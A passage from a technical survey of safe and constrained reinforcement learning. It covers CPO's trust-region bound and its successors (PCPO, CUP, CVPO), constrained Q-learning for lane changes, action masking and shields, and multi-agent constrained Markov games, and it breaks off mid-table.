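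TRPO measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a state $s$, this is

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]=\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation never exceeds $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. If the average KL divergence is at most $\delta$, the average total variation is therefore at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$.

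An algorithm can use the bound by adding the whole error term to the predicted cost and requiring the sum to stay within the limit. If it also subtracts a similar term from the predicted reward and starts from a feasible policy, every later policy is feasible and no update lowers the reward. Achiam and colleagues proved this but did not use the method, because the steps would be too small. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, an average KL divergence of one millionth would add 1.4 to the predicted cost.

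CPO leaves out the error term and relies on a trust region of fixed size. At update $k$ it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat J_C(\pi)\le d,\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta$$

where $\bar D_{KL}$ is the average KL divergence over the states that $\pi_k$ visits. This is where the method first departs from the guarantee of feasibility. The new policy's predicted cost is within the limit, but its true cost may not be. The bound on the error now gives a worst case:

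$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

When an update starts from a feasible policy, the reward can also fall by at most an amount of the same form, with $\varepsilon$ computed from reward advantages. The excess cost doesn't accumulate across updates, because each prediction starts from a new measurement of the current policy's cost.

### The bound in numbers

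Take $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, which means that in no state do the new policy's actions change the expected total cost by more than 0.1. The permitted excess is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times0.99\times0.1}{0.01^2}\approx140$$

If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The bound therefore allows an excess greater than the discounted cost of the worst policy.

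Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma=0.995$ in their experiments, which raises the permitted excess to about 563. The highest possible total at that $\gamma$ is 200, and their limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon$ still at 0.1, guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 would require a $\delta$ of about 0.0000005, roughly 20,000 times smaller than the one they used.

The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound. When the hot machine goes from running fast 30% of the time to 50%, the bound on its cost is about 11, although its true cost is 2.25 and always running fast would cost 9. With $\delta=0.01$, one update could raise the 30% to at most about 36.6%, and the surrogate would be wrong by about 0.04.

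The bound explains the design by showing why smaller steps are safer and why long horizons make prediction harder. But it guarantees very little at the settings people use, and nobody can compute $\varepsilon$ exactly for a robot because it is a maximum over every state. Achiam and colleagues describe their guarantee as "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" in the abstract, and later as constraint satisfaction throughout training. The later wording fits only the version with tiny steps. The case for the practical algorithm depends on how it performs.

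### From the theorem to an algorithm

Even the trust-region problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network with thousands of parameters. CPO therefore replaces the curves with simpler shapes. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's parameters, $g$ for the slope of the surrogate reward, $b$ for the slope of the surrogate cost and $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ for the current excess. The problem becomes

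$$\max_\theta\ g^T(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^T(\theta-\theta_k)\le0,\quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^TH(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta$$

The reward and cost are now linear in the policy parameters. The KL divergence needs a quadratic term because both its value and its slope are zero at the current policy. The Fisher information matrix $H$ describes how strongly each change in the parameters affects the policy's action probabilities.

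These approximations are good for small steps, but the worst-case bound applies to the problem before simplification. A solution to the simplified problem might exceed the original cost limit or leave the original trust region. The learner also has to estimate $g$, $b$, $c$ and $H$ from a limited sample of runs, and the theorem has no term for sampling error.

The simplified problem has a convenient solution:

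$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\frac{1}{\omega}H^{-1}(g-\lambda b)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the multiplier on cost, as in the Lagrangian methods, and $\omega$ is a second multiplier that keeps the step inside the trust region. CPO computes both from scratch at every update by solving a small dual problem, which has a closed-form solution when there is only one cost. If the current step is too small to reach the cost limit, $\lambda$ is zero and the update is the same as TRPO's. On the original fast/slow machine, $\lambda$ becomes 6, the correct value, as soon as a step can reach the limit.

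Inverting $H$ directly would take far too much computation. The largest policy in the experiments had about 9,000 parameters, so $H$ would have about 81 million entries. CPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates $H^{-1}g$ by repeatedly multiplying by $H$. This approximation adds another small error.

A line search then checks the proposed step. If the estimated surrogate cost or KL divergence is too high, the algorithm shortens the step and checks again. This catches errors from the linear and quadratic approximations, but not errors in the surrogate itself, because the algorithm still has no data from the new policy.

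On the hot machine, suppose $p$ has reached 0.45, where the cost is 1.82. The linear prediction of cost reaches the limit at about $p=0.472$, so CPO moves there. The true cost is 2.004, a very small breach that the line search would miss. At the next update, CPO measures this cost and moves $p$ back slightly.

Some breaches are too large to correct within a single trust region. The problem then has no solution, and the worst-case bound no longer applies because it assumes that one exists. In that case, CPO ignores the reward and takes the longest step the trust region allows in the direction that lowers cost:

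$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^TH^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

Achiam and colleagues used this recovery step for a single cost. With several limits, the direction that lowers one cost might raise another.

They also added a safety margin, called cost shaping. A second neural network estimates the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, and the algorithm adds this probability to the cost. The agent therefore incurs a cost before it reaches an unsafe state. Since the added amount is never negative, the true cost cannot be higher than the shaped cost, however poor the network's estimates are. But the size of the margin depends on those estimates, so it may be too small to offset the other errors or so large that the agent gives up reward unnecessarily.

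The estimates of cost advantage also needed tuning. They came from generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which has a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much weight to give to outcomes further ahead. In the more complex environments, a setting of 1 exaggerated the slope of the cost and led to unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues tried three values and chose 0.5.

### Circles, apples and bombs

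The experiments used two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow strip through the middle. The best feasible path therefore cuts off the sides of the circle. In Gather, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches.

Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass and a four-legged "ant" in both Circle and Gather, and a simple humanoid only in Circle. Each combination had a single cost limit, ranging from 0.1 for the point mass in Gather to 10 for the ant and the humanoid in Circle. They averaged the results over five training runs for the point mass and ten for the others.

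"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares CPO with two other methods. The first, TRPO, ignores costs. Agents trained with it broke the limits, which confirmed that the limits ruled out the most rewarding behaviour. The second is a primal-dual method that learns its Lagrange multiplier (the weight given to costs) in the usual way but takes the same trust-region steps as CPO. Any difference between the primal-dual method and CPO should therefore come mainly from how each sets the multiplier.

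CPO brought costs close to the limit in all five environments, and almost exactly to it in the two point-mass environments. The primal-dual agents usually ended within the limit, but some overshot it or became too cautious along the way. In Circle, the primal-dual ant stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350. Then it learned to run, and its cost jumped because the penalty on cost could not rise fast enough. CPO generally controlled costs better without earning less reward.

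One remedy is to start with a high Lagrange multiplier and let it fall. When Achiam and colleagues tried a starting value of 1,000 with the point mass, the agent stayed within the limit but could lose a great deal of reward. They added that this would not have protected the ant, since the multiplier could fall before the ant learned to run.

The comparison is fair to the ordinary multiplier update, which was tested at two learning rates, with the better one reported. It doesn't cover newer versions such as Stooke and colleagues' PID controller, which appeared three years later.

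Most of the learning curves plot the shaped cost, which the algorithm limited, rather than the number of unsafe steps. Gather with the point mass is the exception, because its runs were only 15 steps long and needed no shaping. A separate test plotted the true cost with and without shaping. Shaping generally improved compliance and made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error, though CPO nearly met the limit without shaping.

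Another test compared CPO with fixed penalties on the ant in the Circle task. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant pursued reward and incurred very high constraint costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided those costs but never learned to earn reward. The test isn't evidence that CPO is better than learning the weight during training, which also removes the need to choose one.

All of this took place in simulation, and a policy near the limit may still do a lot of harm. Between updates, the ant in Circle took 100,000 steps in runs of 500. A policy at a limit of 10 could spend 2,000 or more of those steps outside the safe strip before the next update while still meeting CPO's constraint. Averages over ten training runs can also hide one run that went badly. The designer of a factory robot would have to set the limit low enough that people would accept the resulting number of breaches while the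 robot learns.

### Getting back inside the limit

CPO's formulation is still in use, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from CPO's surrogates and trust region. Most successors have tried to fix particular weaknesses in CPO.

In an early criticism of the recovery step, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) argued in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* that an agent may learn slowly if it stops pursuing reward to reduce cost. Their method, PCPO, first takes an ordinary TRPO step towards higher reward. It then projects the result back onto the limit by moving to the closest policy whose predicted cost is acceptable. The hot machine would go from 45% fast to about 52%, then back to 47.2%, which CPO reaches directly. With many parameters, the two methods can end up at different policies.

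A closest acceptable policy exists even after a large breach, so PCPO needs no separate recovery step. When the current policy is feasible, PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO. When it isn't, the worst-case excess over the limit grows with the size of the current breach. These results apply when PCPO measures closeness by KL divergence. In the experiments, using Euclidean distance between parameters instead kept costs lower, but the reward tended to fluctuate more.

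Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues tested PCPO on Circle, Gather and two traffic simulations with fairness limits. In one simulation, no light was supposed to stay red for more than seven seconds, and in the other, no human driver was supposed to drive slowly for more than ten. On average, PCPO had over 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and around 15% more reward. It was the only method to find feasible policies on every task. But every method used a $\delta$ of 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in the original CPO experiments, and such small steps make the straight-line approximation more accurate.

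*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) redefines the distance between policies so that every trust region contains only safe ones. The resulting method, C-TRPO, earned competitive rewards with smaller breaches than common alternatives. But the learner has to estimate the cost, and an error can put the policy outside the limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the update is then undefined, so C-TRPO needs a recovery step. The paper's own method, C3PO, approximates C-TRPO with a penalty that still works after a breach. The designer has to choose the penalty's weight and may have to change it during training, which brings back some of the tuning that CPO was supposed to remove.

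### Simpler optimisation

The matrix $H$ has also drawn complaints. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes CPO as more mathematically structured but more complex to implement than a Lagrangian version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that keeps updates small without using $H$. Belouadah and colleagues say the burden of handling this matrix is one reason researchers moved towards simpler methods.

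In *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) kept PCPO's two stages but removed the linear and quadratic approximations. They argued that no theory establishes how far these approximations are from the original problem. Their method, CUP, optimises the surrogates directly, using the kind of gradient steps that train most neural networks. For the projection, it returns to learning the Lagrange multiplier, which CPO had calculated afresh at each update.

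CUP also has a bound that covers GAE, which CPO used in practice but left out of its theorem. The new bound includes CPO's as a special case, but for most other settings of GAE it grows with the number of states, which is infinite for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. The theory is therefore formally closer to practice, but the bound is even less informative about the robots in the experiments.

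The experimental results were better. CUP's average cost was within the limit on all five simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs each. On the swimmer task, where the limit was 24.5, CUP's cost was 23.3 and PCPO's was 74.4. CPO exceeded three of the five limits. PCPO exceeded four, one of them only narrowly, although it had succeeded on every task it was tested on in 2020.

### Reusing old data

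CPO discards its data after every update, because the surrogate needs states that the current policy visited. This waste matters more than usual in safety problems, because collecting new data can mean more breaches. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) introduces CVPO, a method that can also learn from older data. It splits the update into computing what the agent should do and training the network to do it.

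In the first stage, CVPO takes a batch of recorded states and calculates a target distribution over actions for each one. For current policy $\pi$, the target is

$$q(a|s)=\frac{\pi(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the expected totals of reward and cost after taking the action, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The price $\lambda$ enforces the cost limit, and $\eta$ keeps the target close to the current policy. Finding them is a convex problem with only two unknowns, which standard software can solve reliably. On the original machine, a price of 6 would leave the policy unchanged, and a lower or higher one would shift it part of the way towards fast or slow.

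In the second stage, the network learns to imitate the target through supervised learning, again within a trust region. If this region is smaller than the one in the first stage, the next target is feasible even when the network imitates the current one badly. This does not protect against wrong estimates of $Q_c$.

CVPO's worst-case bound resembles CPO's but is slightly looser. With the same numbers as before, it permits an excess of about 150. Liu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with simulated vehicles and point robots, some of which had to avoid moving obstacles. For the same reward, CVPO incurred between a hundredth and a thousandth of the total cost of methods that use only fresh data, including CPO. Much of that reduction probably comes from reusing data, since CVPO needed far fewer steps in the environment. However, it needs more computation per update.

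After training, at least three quarters of CVPO's measured costs were below the limit, but up to a quarter could still be above it, and the calculation only limits an average over states. The result is therefore too weak to support Liu and colleagues' interpretation that CVPO satisfies the constraint in each state and not just on average. The target also keeps some probability on every action that the current policy might take, however high its cost, because its formula uses an exponential, which is always greater than zero.

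## Third view: remove forbidden actions from the value update

Policies learned with Lagrangian and trust-region methods can still take a harmful action with low probability. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) removes such actions altogether. Kalweit and colleagues argue that neither a limit on an expected total nor a penalty guarantees that the agent follows its rules at every moment. Their agent works out which actions the rules allow in each state and considers only those when it learns. They applied the method to a car changing lanes on a motorway, where each lane change has to be safe in itself.

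### How Q-learning works

Q-learning estimates $Q^*(s,a)$, the action-values of the best possible policy. Suppose the agent takes $a$ in $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. It forms a target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

and moves its old estimate part of the way towards it:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(y-Q(s,a)\big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The update uses the maximum because it values the next state as if the agent will take the best available action there. Under suitable conditions, the estimates converge to the true values, and the best policy is then to take the action with the highest estimate in each state.

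The target needs only a recorded transition, which any policy could have produced. Q-learning can therefore use data that CPO has to discard, such as old data or data from another driver. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of estimates with a neural network and trains it on random batches of stored transitions. A second copy of the network, which changes more slowly, supplies the estimates in the target to keep it from jumping after every update.

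### The safe action set

Constrained Q-learning gives each constraint $k$ a function $c_k(s,a)$ that scores an action in a state, and a threshold $\beta_k$. The safe action set contains the actions that satisfy every constraint:

$$S_C(s)=\{a:\ c_k(s,a)\le\beta_k\ \text{for every } k\}$$

The target then takes its maximum over this set only:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'\in S_C(s')}Q(s',a')$$

When the agent acts, it also chooses the best action from the set. Constrained DQN makes the same change to a deep Q-network and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

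Kalweit and colleagues describe the problem as a CMDP, but these thresholds apply to each action separately, so they are state-wise constraints, which must hold at every step. On the fast/slow machine, a threshold of 0 on the cost of a step allows only "slow", for a reward of 40, and a threshold of 1 allows running fast all the time. No threshold gives the policy that runs fast 20% of the time. This is a drawback if the rule limits total wear, but not if the rule is never to run fast while someone has a hand in the machine, because a limit on the average would be the wrong constraint there.

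### Filtering too late

A designer could also train the agent without constraints and block forbidden actions only when it acts. Kalweit and colleagues call this safe policy extraction and use a small example to show what goes wrong.

An agent first chooses between an upper and a lower path. The lower path is safe and gives a reward of 2. The upper path leads to a second fork, where one branch passes through an unsafe state and gives a reward of 3, and the other is safe and gives a reward of 1. Without discounting, the three methods behave as follows.

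| Method | Estimated value of the upper path | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 3 | Goes up, then through the unsafe state | 3 |
| Safe policy extraction | 3 | Goes up, then takes the safe branch | 1 |
| Constrained Q-learning | 1 | Goes down | 2 |

With safe policy extraction, the agent goes up because it expects to collect 3. The filter removes the forbidden action only at the second fork, when the agent can no longer take the lower path. Constrained Q-learning also obeys the rule, but it applies the filter while it learns. The second fork is therefore worth 1, and this lower value passes back to the first fork, so the agent takes the rule into account while the lower path is still available.

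### Limits over several steps

Some rules concern more than one action. For passenger comfort, Kalweit and colleagues wanted the car to change lanes at most twice in 10 seconds. A discounted total expresses this rule badly. If the car makes a decision every two seconds and $\gamma=0.9$, a lane change eight seconds from now counts as about 0.66 of a change, and one a minute from now still counts as 0.04. The designer would have to adjust the discount factor and the limit together until they roughly covered 10 seconds.

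Constrained Q-learning instead adds up the cost over the next $H$ steps, without discounting:

$$\mathcal{J}_H^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}j_{t+i}\ \Big|\ s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big]$$

For the comfort rule, $j$ is 1 for a lane change and 0 otherwise, and $H$ is 5. An action is in the safe set if $\mathcal{J}_5^\pi(s,a)\le2$.

The agent learns these sums with truncated value functions, which build up the horizon one step at a time. The one-step value $\mathcal{J}_1$ is just the immediate cost. The target for each longer horizon is

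$$j_t+\mathcal{J}_{h-1}(s_{t+1},a'),\qquad a'=\arg\max_{a\in S_C(s_{t+1})}Q(s_{t+1},a)$$

so the two-step estimate uses the one-step estimate at the next state, the three-step estimate uses the two-step one, and so on.

These are estimates from data, so an error can put a forbidden action in the safe set. They are also expectations. Suppose that after some action the car makes no lane changes half the time and four the other half. The expected number is 2, so the action passes, although half of the runs break the rule. This is the same averaging that Kalweit and colleagues objected to, but over 10 seconds instead of a whole run.

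### Does an improved policy stay safe?

Kalweit and colleagues state a theorem that constrained policy iteration, a simplified version of their method, converges to the best deterministic policy that satisfies multi-step constraints. Each round first finds the actions that satisfy the constraints if the agent follows its *current* policy afterwards, then changes the policy to take the best of those actions in every state.

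The proof shows that each new action is safe if the agent follows the old policy afterwards. But the agent has just replaced that policy, so it will follow the new one. The proof never shows that each new action is safe under the new policy, which it also needs to start another round.

The fast/slow machine is a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose the rule allows at most one fast step in any five, and the current policy is "always slow". One fast step followed by four slow ones has a total of 1, so "fast" is in the safe set. It also has a higher reward, so the new policy chooses it. But the machine has only one state, so the new policy runs fast at every step and the total is 5. In the next round, "fast" has a total of 5, and "slow" followed by four fast steps has a total of 4, so the method has no safe action to choose.

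For simpler rules the result is sound. If a rule forbids certain actions in certain states whatever happens later, the safe sets stay the same from round to round. As long as every state has at least one allowed action, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, and the usual convergence results for Q-learning apply. The proof itself uses a count of breaches of such rules over the next $H$ steps, with none allowed. Even then, the horizon must be long enough. If a lorry needs eight steps to stop, a five-step check lets it keep its speed until it is too late to stop.

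Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, distinguish safe states from feasible ones, which the proof does not do. A state is safe if it satisfies every constraint now, and feasible for a policy if that policy will continue to satisfy them. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds the missing condition to the update. From any state that is feasible under the current policy, the new policy must keep the agent among such states, so the feasible region can grow but not shrink. Outside the region, the update ignores reward and only reduces risk. For limits on an expected total, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) relies on small steps, much like CPO. If the current policy is feasible and the update is small enough, the next policy is also feasible.

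The designer can also rewrite the rule. If the state records how long ago the machine last ran fast, "at most one fast step in five" becomes "do not run fast within four steps of the last fast step". The new rule forbids particular actions in particular states, so its safe sets are fixed. The best policy then runs fast at every fifth step, starting with the first, for a discounted reward of about 54.7. Its discounted cost of 2.44 exceeds the original limit of 2 because the first fast step counts in full, so the rewritten rule allows a policy that the original limit rules out.

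### Trees and lane changes

The first experiment extended the small example into trees with one to ten tempting but unsafe branches. Kalweit and colleagues compared constrained Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning that received a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. Constrained Q-learning needed 25% fewer samples with one branch and up to 90% fewer with ten. This difference mostly reflects how much it helps to know the rules in advance. The constrained agent could rule out every unsafe branch from the start, whereas the ordinary agent had to enter each one to learn that it was unsafe.

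The main experiment used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The agent could keep its lane, move left or move right, and earned

$$r=1-\frac{|v-v_{\text{desired}}|}{v_{\text{desired}}}$$

so driving 10% below the desired speed $v_{\text{desired}}$ paid 0.9. Besides the comfort limit, it had to avoid unsafe lane changes and keep right when there was a gap of at least 10 seconds. All methods trained on the same 500,000 logged transitions, which came from an exploratory policy. Kalweit and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested it in traffic of 20 to 80 vehicles.

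Constrained DQN was the only method that satisfied all the constraints at every step, and it also drove fast and varied least between runs. Safe policy extraction did worst, staying in its starting lane in every run, so filtering too late hurt performance on the motorway as well as in the three-path example.

The other two comparisons are weaker evidence about the alternatives. One agent used reward shaping, with a fixed penalty for every lane change and for every lane away from the right-hand one. The comfort rule allows two lane changes in 10 seconds and the keep-right rule applies only when there is a gap, so this agent was penalised for many actions that the rules permit. The other agent had penalties added to its network's training loss. Kalweit and colleagues call this a Lagrangian method, but they chose the weights by random search over 50 settings and kept them fixed. Neither agent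 adjusted a multiplier during training, so the experiment doesn't show that constrained DQN beats the learned penalties of Tessler, Stooke and their colleagues. Both agents also had the safety filter when they acted and had no safety violations, so the differences were in speed, comfort and keeping right.

Kalweit and colleagues also trained constrained DQN on HighD, which contains 147 hours of overhead recordings of German motorways. They extracted the five seconds before and after each lane change, which gave about 20,000 transitions and 5,000 lane changes. In simulated traffic, this agent did as well as the one trained on simulated data with 20 to 40 vehicles, but fell behind with 50 or more. It still did better than safe policy extraction. They call this a major step towards real systems, though the tests took place in the simulator.

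A follow-up paper, *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020), used the same restricted target for imitation. The algorithm inferred a reward from demonstrations by drivers who did not follow the constraints, then learned to maximise it within the safe action sets. About 30 minutes of demonstrations produced competent lane changing in SUMO.

### What kept the simulated car safe

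A hand-written planner, rather than the learning algorithm, marked which lane changes were dangerous. It assumed that the surrounding traffic would keep a constant speed. If a driver behind suddenly accelerates, the planner can mark a lane change as safe when it isn't, and the agent will treat it as allowed. A separate controller in the simulator handled acceleration and the distance to the car in front.

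Kalweit and colleagues also declared that driving straight on is always safe and gave safety priority when constraints conflicted, which guaranteed that the agent always had a permitted action. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a lane-change system in which adaptive cruise control takes over if the filter leaves no safe action. On a real road, staying in lane can be the wrong choice, for example when braking alone won't avoid an obstacle ahead.

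Training on a fixed batch also meant that the agent did not explore, so the experiment doesn't test whether constrained Q-learning is safe while it collects its own data. CPO was originally designed to provide that safety. Constrained Q-learning would probably provide it too if the planner were correct, since the filter applies from the first action. But it needs someone to supply knowledge about costs before it starts, whereas CPO's agent has to learn about them from experience.

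### Masks and shields

Action masking is the general name for removing actions before the agent chooses. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) notes that designers can write masks by hand or train a model to produce them.

Masking also works for policies that output probabilities. The network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the sum. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) explains that a mask sets the score of a forbidden action to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. If three actions each have a probability of one third and the mask removes one, the others rise to one half. Training uses these adjusted probabilities.

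A shield is a module that checks the agent's chosen action and changes it if necessary. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes replacing an unsafe action with a safe one from projecting it onto the nearest safe one. Projection suits continuous actions such as steering. Both methods can recreate the problem of filtering too late. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises updating the value estimates with the action the agent executes, not the one it proposed. In the three-path example, the agent would then learn that the upper path gives a reward of 1, even if it kept proposing the unsafe branch.

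A proof of safety requires a model of how actions lead to danger. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates such a model automatically from a grid world and computes the shield once, before training. In one of its tasks, the agent must avoid an adversary. The shield is computed for the worst moves the adversary could make, so the agent can concentrate on the task instead of learning to escape by trial and error.

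Shields work best for absolute rules. If the permitted probability of disaster is zero, a shield is known to be able to make every policy safe without interfering with any policy that was already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any permitted probability strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can do both.

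The proof uses a small example in which a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the rule allows disaster in at most half of all runs. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room, whichever it is, meets the limit, but one that takes it in both always ends in disaster. Whether the fatal action is acceptable in one room therefore depends on what the policy does in the other. When an agent in the first room chooses the fatal action, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the second. Blocking the action may interfere with a policy that was within the limit, and allowing the fatal action in both rooms breaks the limit. The earlier left-and-right example had the same kind of dependence.

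Some shields avoid this problem by judging each action locally and blocking any that raises the risk too much. Heck and colleagues show that such filters don't guarantee that the total risk stays within a limit. In a simulated power-management task, a greedy agent failed with probability 0.479, against a limit of 0.2. The local filter they tested allowed all the agent's actions and so left the risk unchanged. Their own online shield records past choices and permits new ones only when the total risk stays within the limit. It cut the risk to 0.062 and allowed 87% of the agent's actions, compared with 77% for a zero-risk shield. However, it needs a complete model of the environment, and the choices it permits depend on the order in which they arise.

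### Learning which actions are safe

Where no model or planner exists, the agent has to learn the safe set as well. One approach defines safety without reference to the current policy, which avoids the flaw in the convergence proof. Let $h(s)$ be positive when state $s$ breaks a constraint. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the value

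$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

which is the worst violation on the way ahead if the agent does its best to avoid one. A state is feasible if this value is at most zero, so that some policy could stay safe from there for ever. The set no longer changes when the policy does, but the agent has to estimate it from data.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) learns a similar value for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. It trains this value on stored data because unsafe transitions are rare in new runs, and it treats an action as feasible only if the action's value exceeds a margin that allows for noise. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) predicts safety over a fixed number of steps, as truncated value functions do, and then changes the proposed action only as much as needed to make it safe.

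Hao and colleagues give the agent a risk score that rises as a breach approaches. In the simplest version, a state scores $\gamma^N$ if the policy will first break a constraint $N$ steps later, and zero if it never will. With $\gamma=0.9$, a breach ten steps away scores 0.35 and a breach one step away scores 0.9. In a simulated braking task, their method stayed feasible from every state they tested, and its reward was on average 1.05% from the optimum. Their guarantee that updates reduce risk assumes exact gradients, which a learner working from samples doesn't have.

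Errors in the learned values also move the boundary of the safe set. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) corrects for the average error in predicted cost but describes the correction as a heuristic. It uses the predicted set only to guide training and does not change the executed actions. *ProSh* (2025) shields the executed actions and tracks the remaining risk in the state. Its safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of its backup value estimate, and the theory covers only deterministic environments.

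There is a further difficulty if the agent must never enter an unsafe state even to learn. It then has no data on forbidden actions, and a neural network may guess that they are valuable. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, start from a cautious behaviour policy $\pi_b$ that stays in safe states, and pull the estimates towards it. With $\tilde\pi_b$ as a slightly smoothed version that gives every action some probability, their target is

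$$y=r+\gamma\lambda\ln\sum_{a'}\tilde\pi_b(a'|s')\,e^{Q(s',a')/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose that at the second fork of the three-path example, $\tilde\pi_b$ takes the unsafe branch with probability 0.01, and the network guesses that this branch pays 3. With $\lambda=1$, the fork is worth 1.06 and the lower path looks better, as it should. With $\lambda=0.2$, the fork is worth 2.08 and the upper path looks better. A hard mask would give 1 in both cases, but it requires someone to know that the branch is unsafe.

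Lim and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake, a small grid with holes in the ice, and CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. On FrozenLake, it learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning did from the same cautious policy. On CartPole, it usually kept the pole closer to upright than other methods with similar returns. But with continuous actions and a behaviour policy that imperfectly imitated recorded data, the agent became too cautious and its returns were low.

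## Fourth view: place the constraint on the team

Actions that are safe on their own can be dangerous in combination. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. A filter that checked each car separately would let both cross, because crossing is safe for either one alone.

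A cost function can score what the two cars do together, which is the main reason to think that CMDPs extend to groups. If a rule concerns the group, the designer can put the limit on the group and leave the agents to learn how to meet it. In *SafeDiSTL*, for example, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) trained four simulated robots that had to stay close enough together to relay messages. No robot can keep such a network connected by itself, and it may not matter which of them closes a gap. The cost measures the widest gap the messages have to cross, so it applies to the team directly.

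### Constrained Markov games

A Markov game is an MDP in which several agents act at once. At each step, agent $i$ chooses an action $a^i$, and the choices of all $n$ agents form the joint action $\mathbf{a}=(a^1,\dots,a^n)$, which affects the next state. Most of this research covers cooperative games, in which the agents share one reward. A constrained Markov game adds cost functions and limits, as a CMDP does.

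An individual cost belongs to one agent and depends on the state and that agent's own action:

$$J_C^i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C^i(s_t,a_t^i)\Big]\le d^i$$

A shared cost belongs to the team and depends on the state and the joint action:

$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big]\le d$$

Gu and colleagues give each agent its own costs, and one agent can raise another's costs only by changing the next state. For instance, a car that crosses on a red light may not endanger other cars at that moment, but the traffic it causes may soon create hazards for them. Zheng and colleagues use a shared cost, which can also depend on what several agents do in the same step.

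A designer can often turn a shared cost into individual ones. If the next state records what happened, each agent can have its own copy of a cost on that state. Gu and colleagues do this in their experiments, where several agents each move some of a robot's joints and the cost depends on where the robot's torso ends up.

### Why not train one large agent?

If a single controller saw the whole state and chose the joint action, a constrained Markov game would be an ordinary CMDP, and all the earlier methods and theorems would apply.

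The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five possible actions, three agents have 125 joint actions and ten agents have 9,765,625. A Q-learning agent would have to compare all of them at every step.

The agents may also see only part of the state. A warehouse robot that sees only its own aisle cannot follow a policy that depends on what is happening in other aisles. A common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the networks that estimate value can use information from the whole team, but each agent's policy uses only what that agent will see when it acts.

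Separate policies have a less obvious drawback. Suppose we extend the fast/slow machine example to two machines that feed the same production line, which jams if they run at different speeds.

| Speeds | Reward per step | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| Both fast | 10 | 1 |
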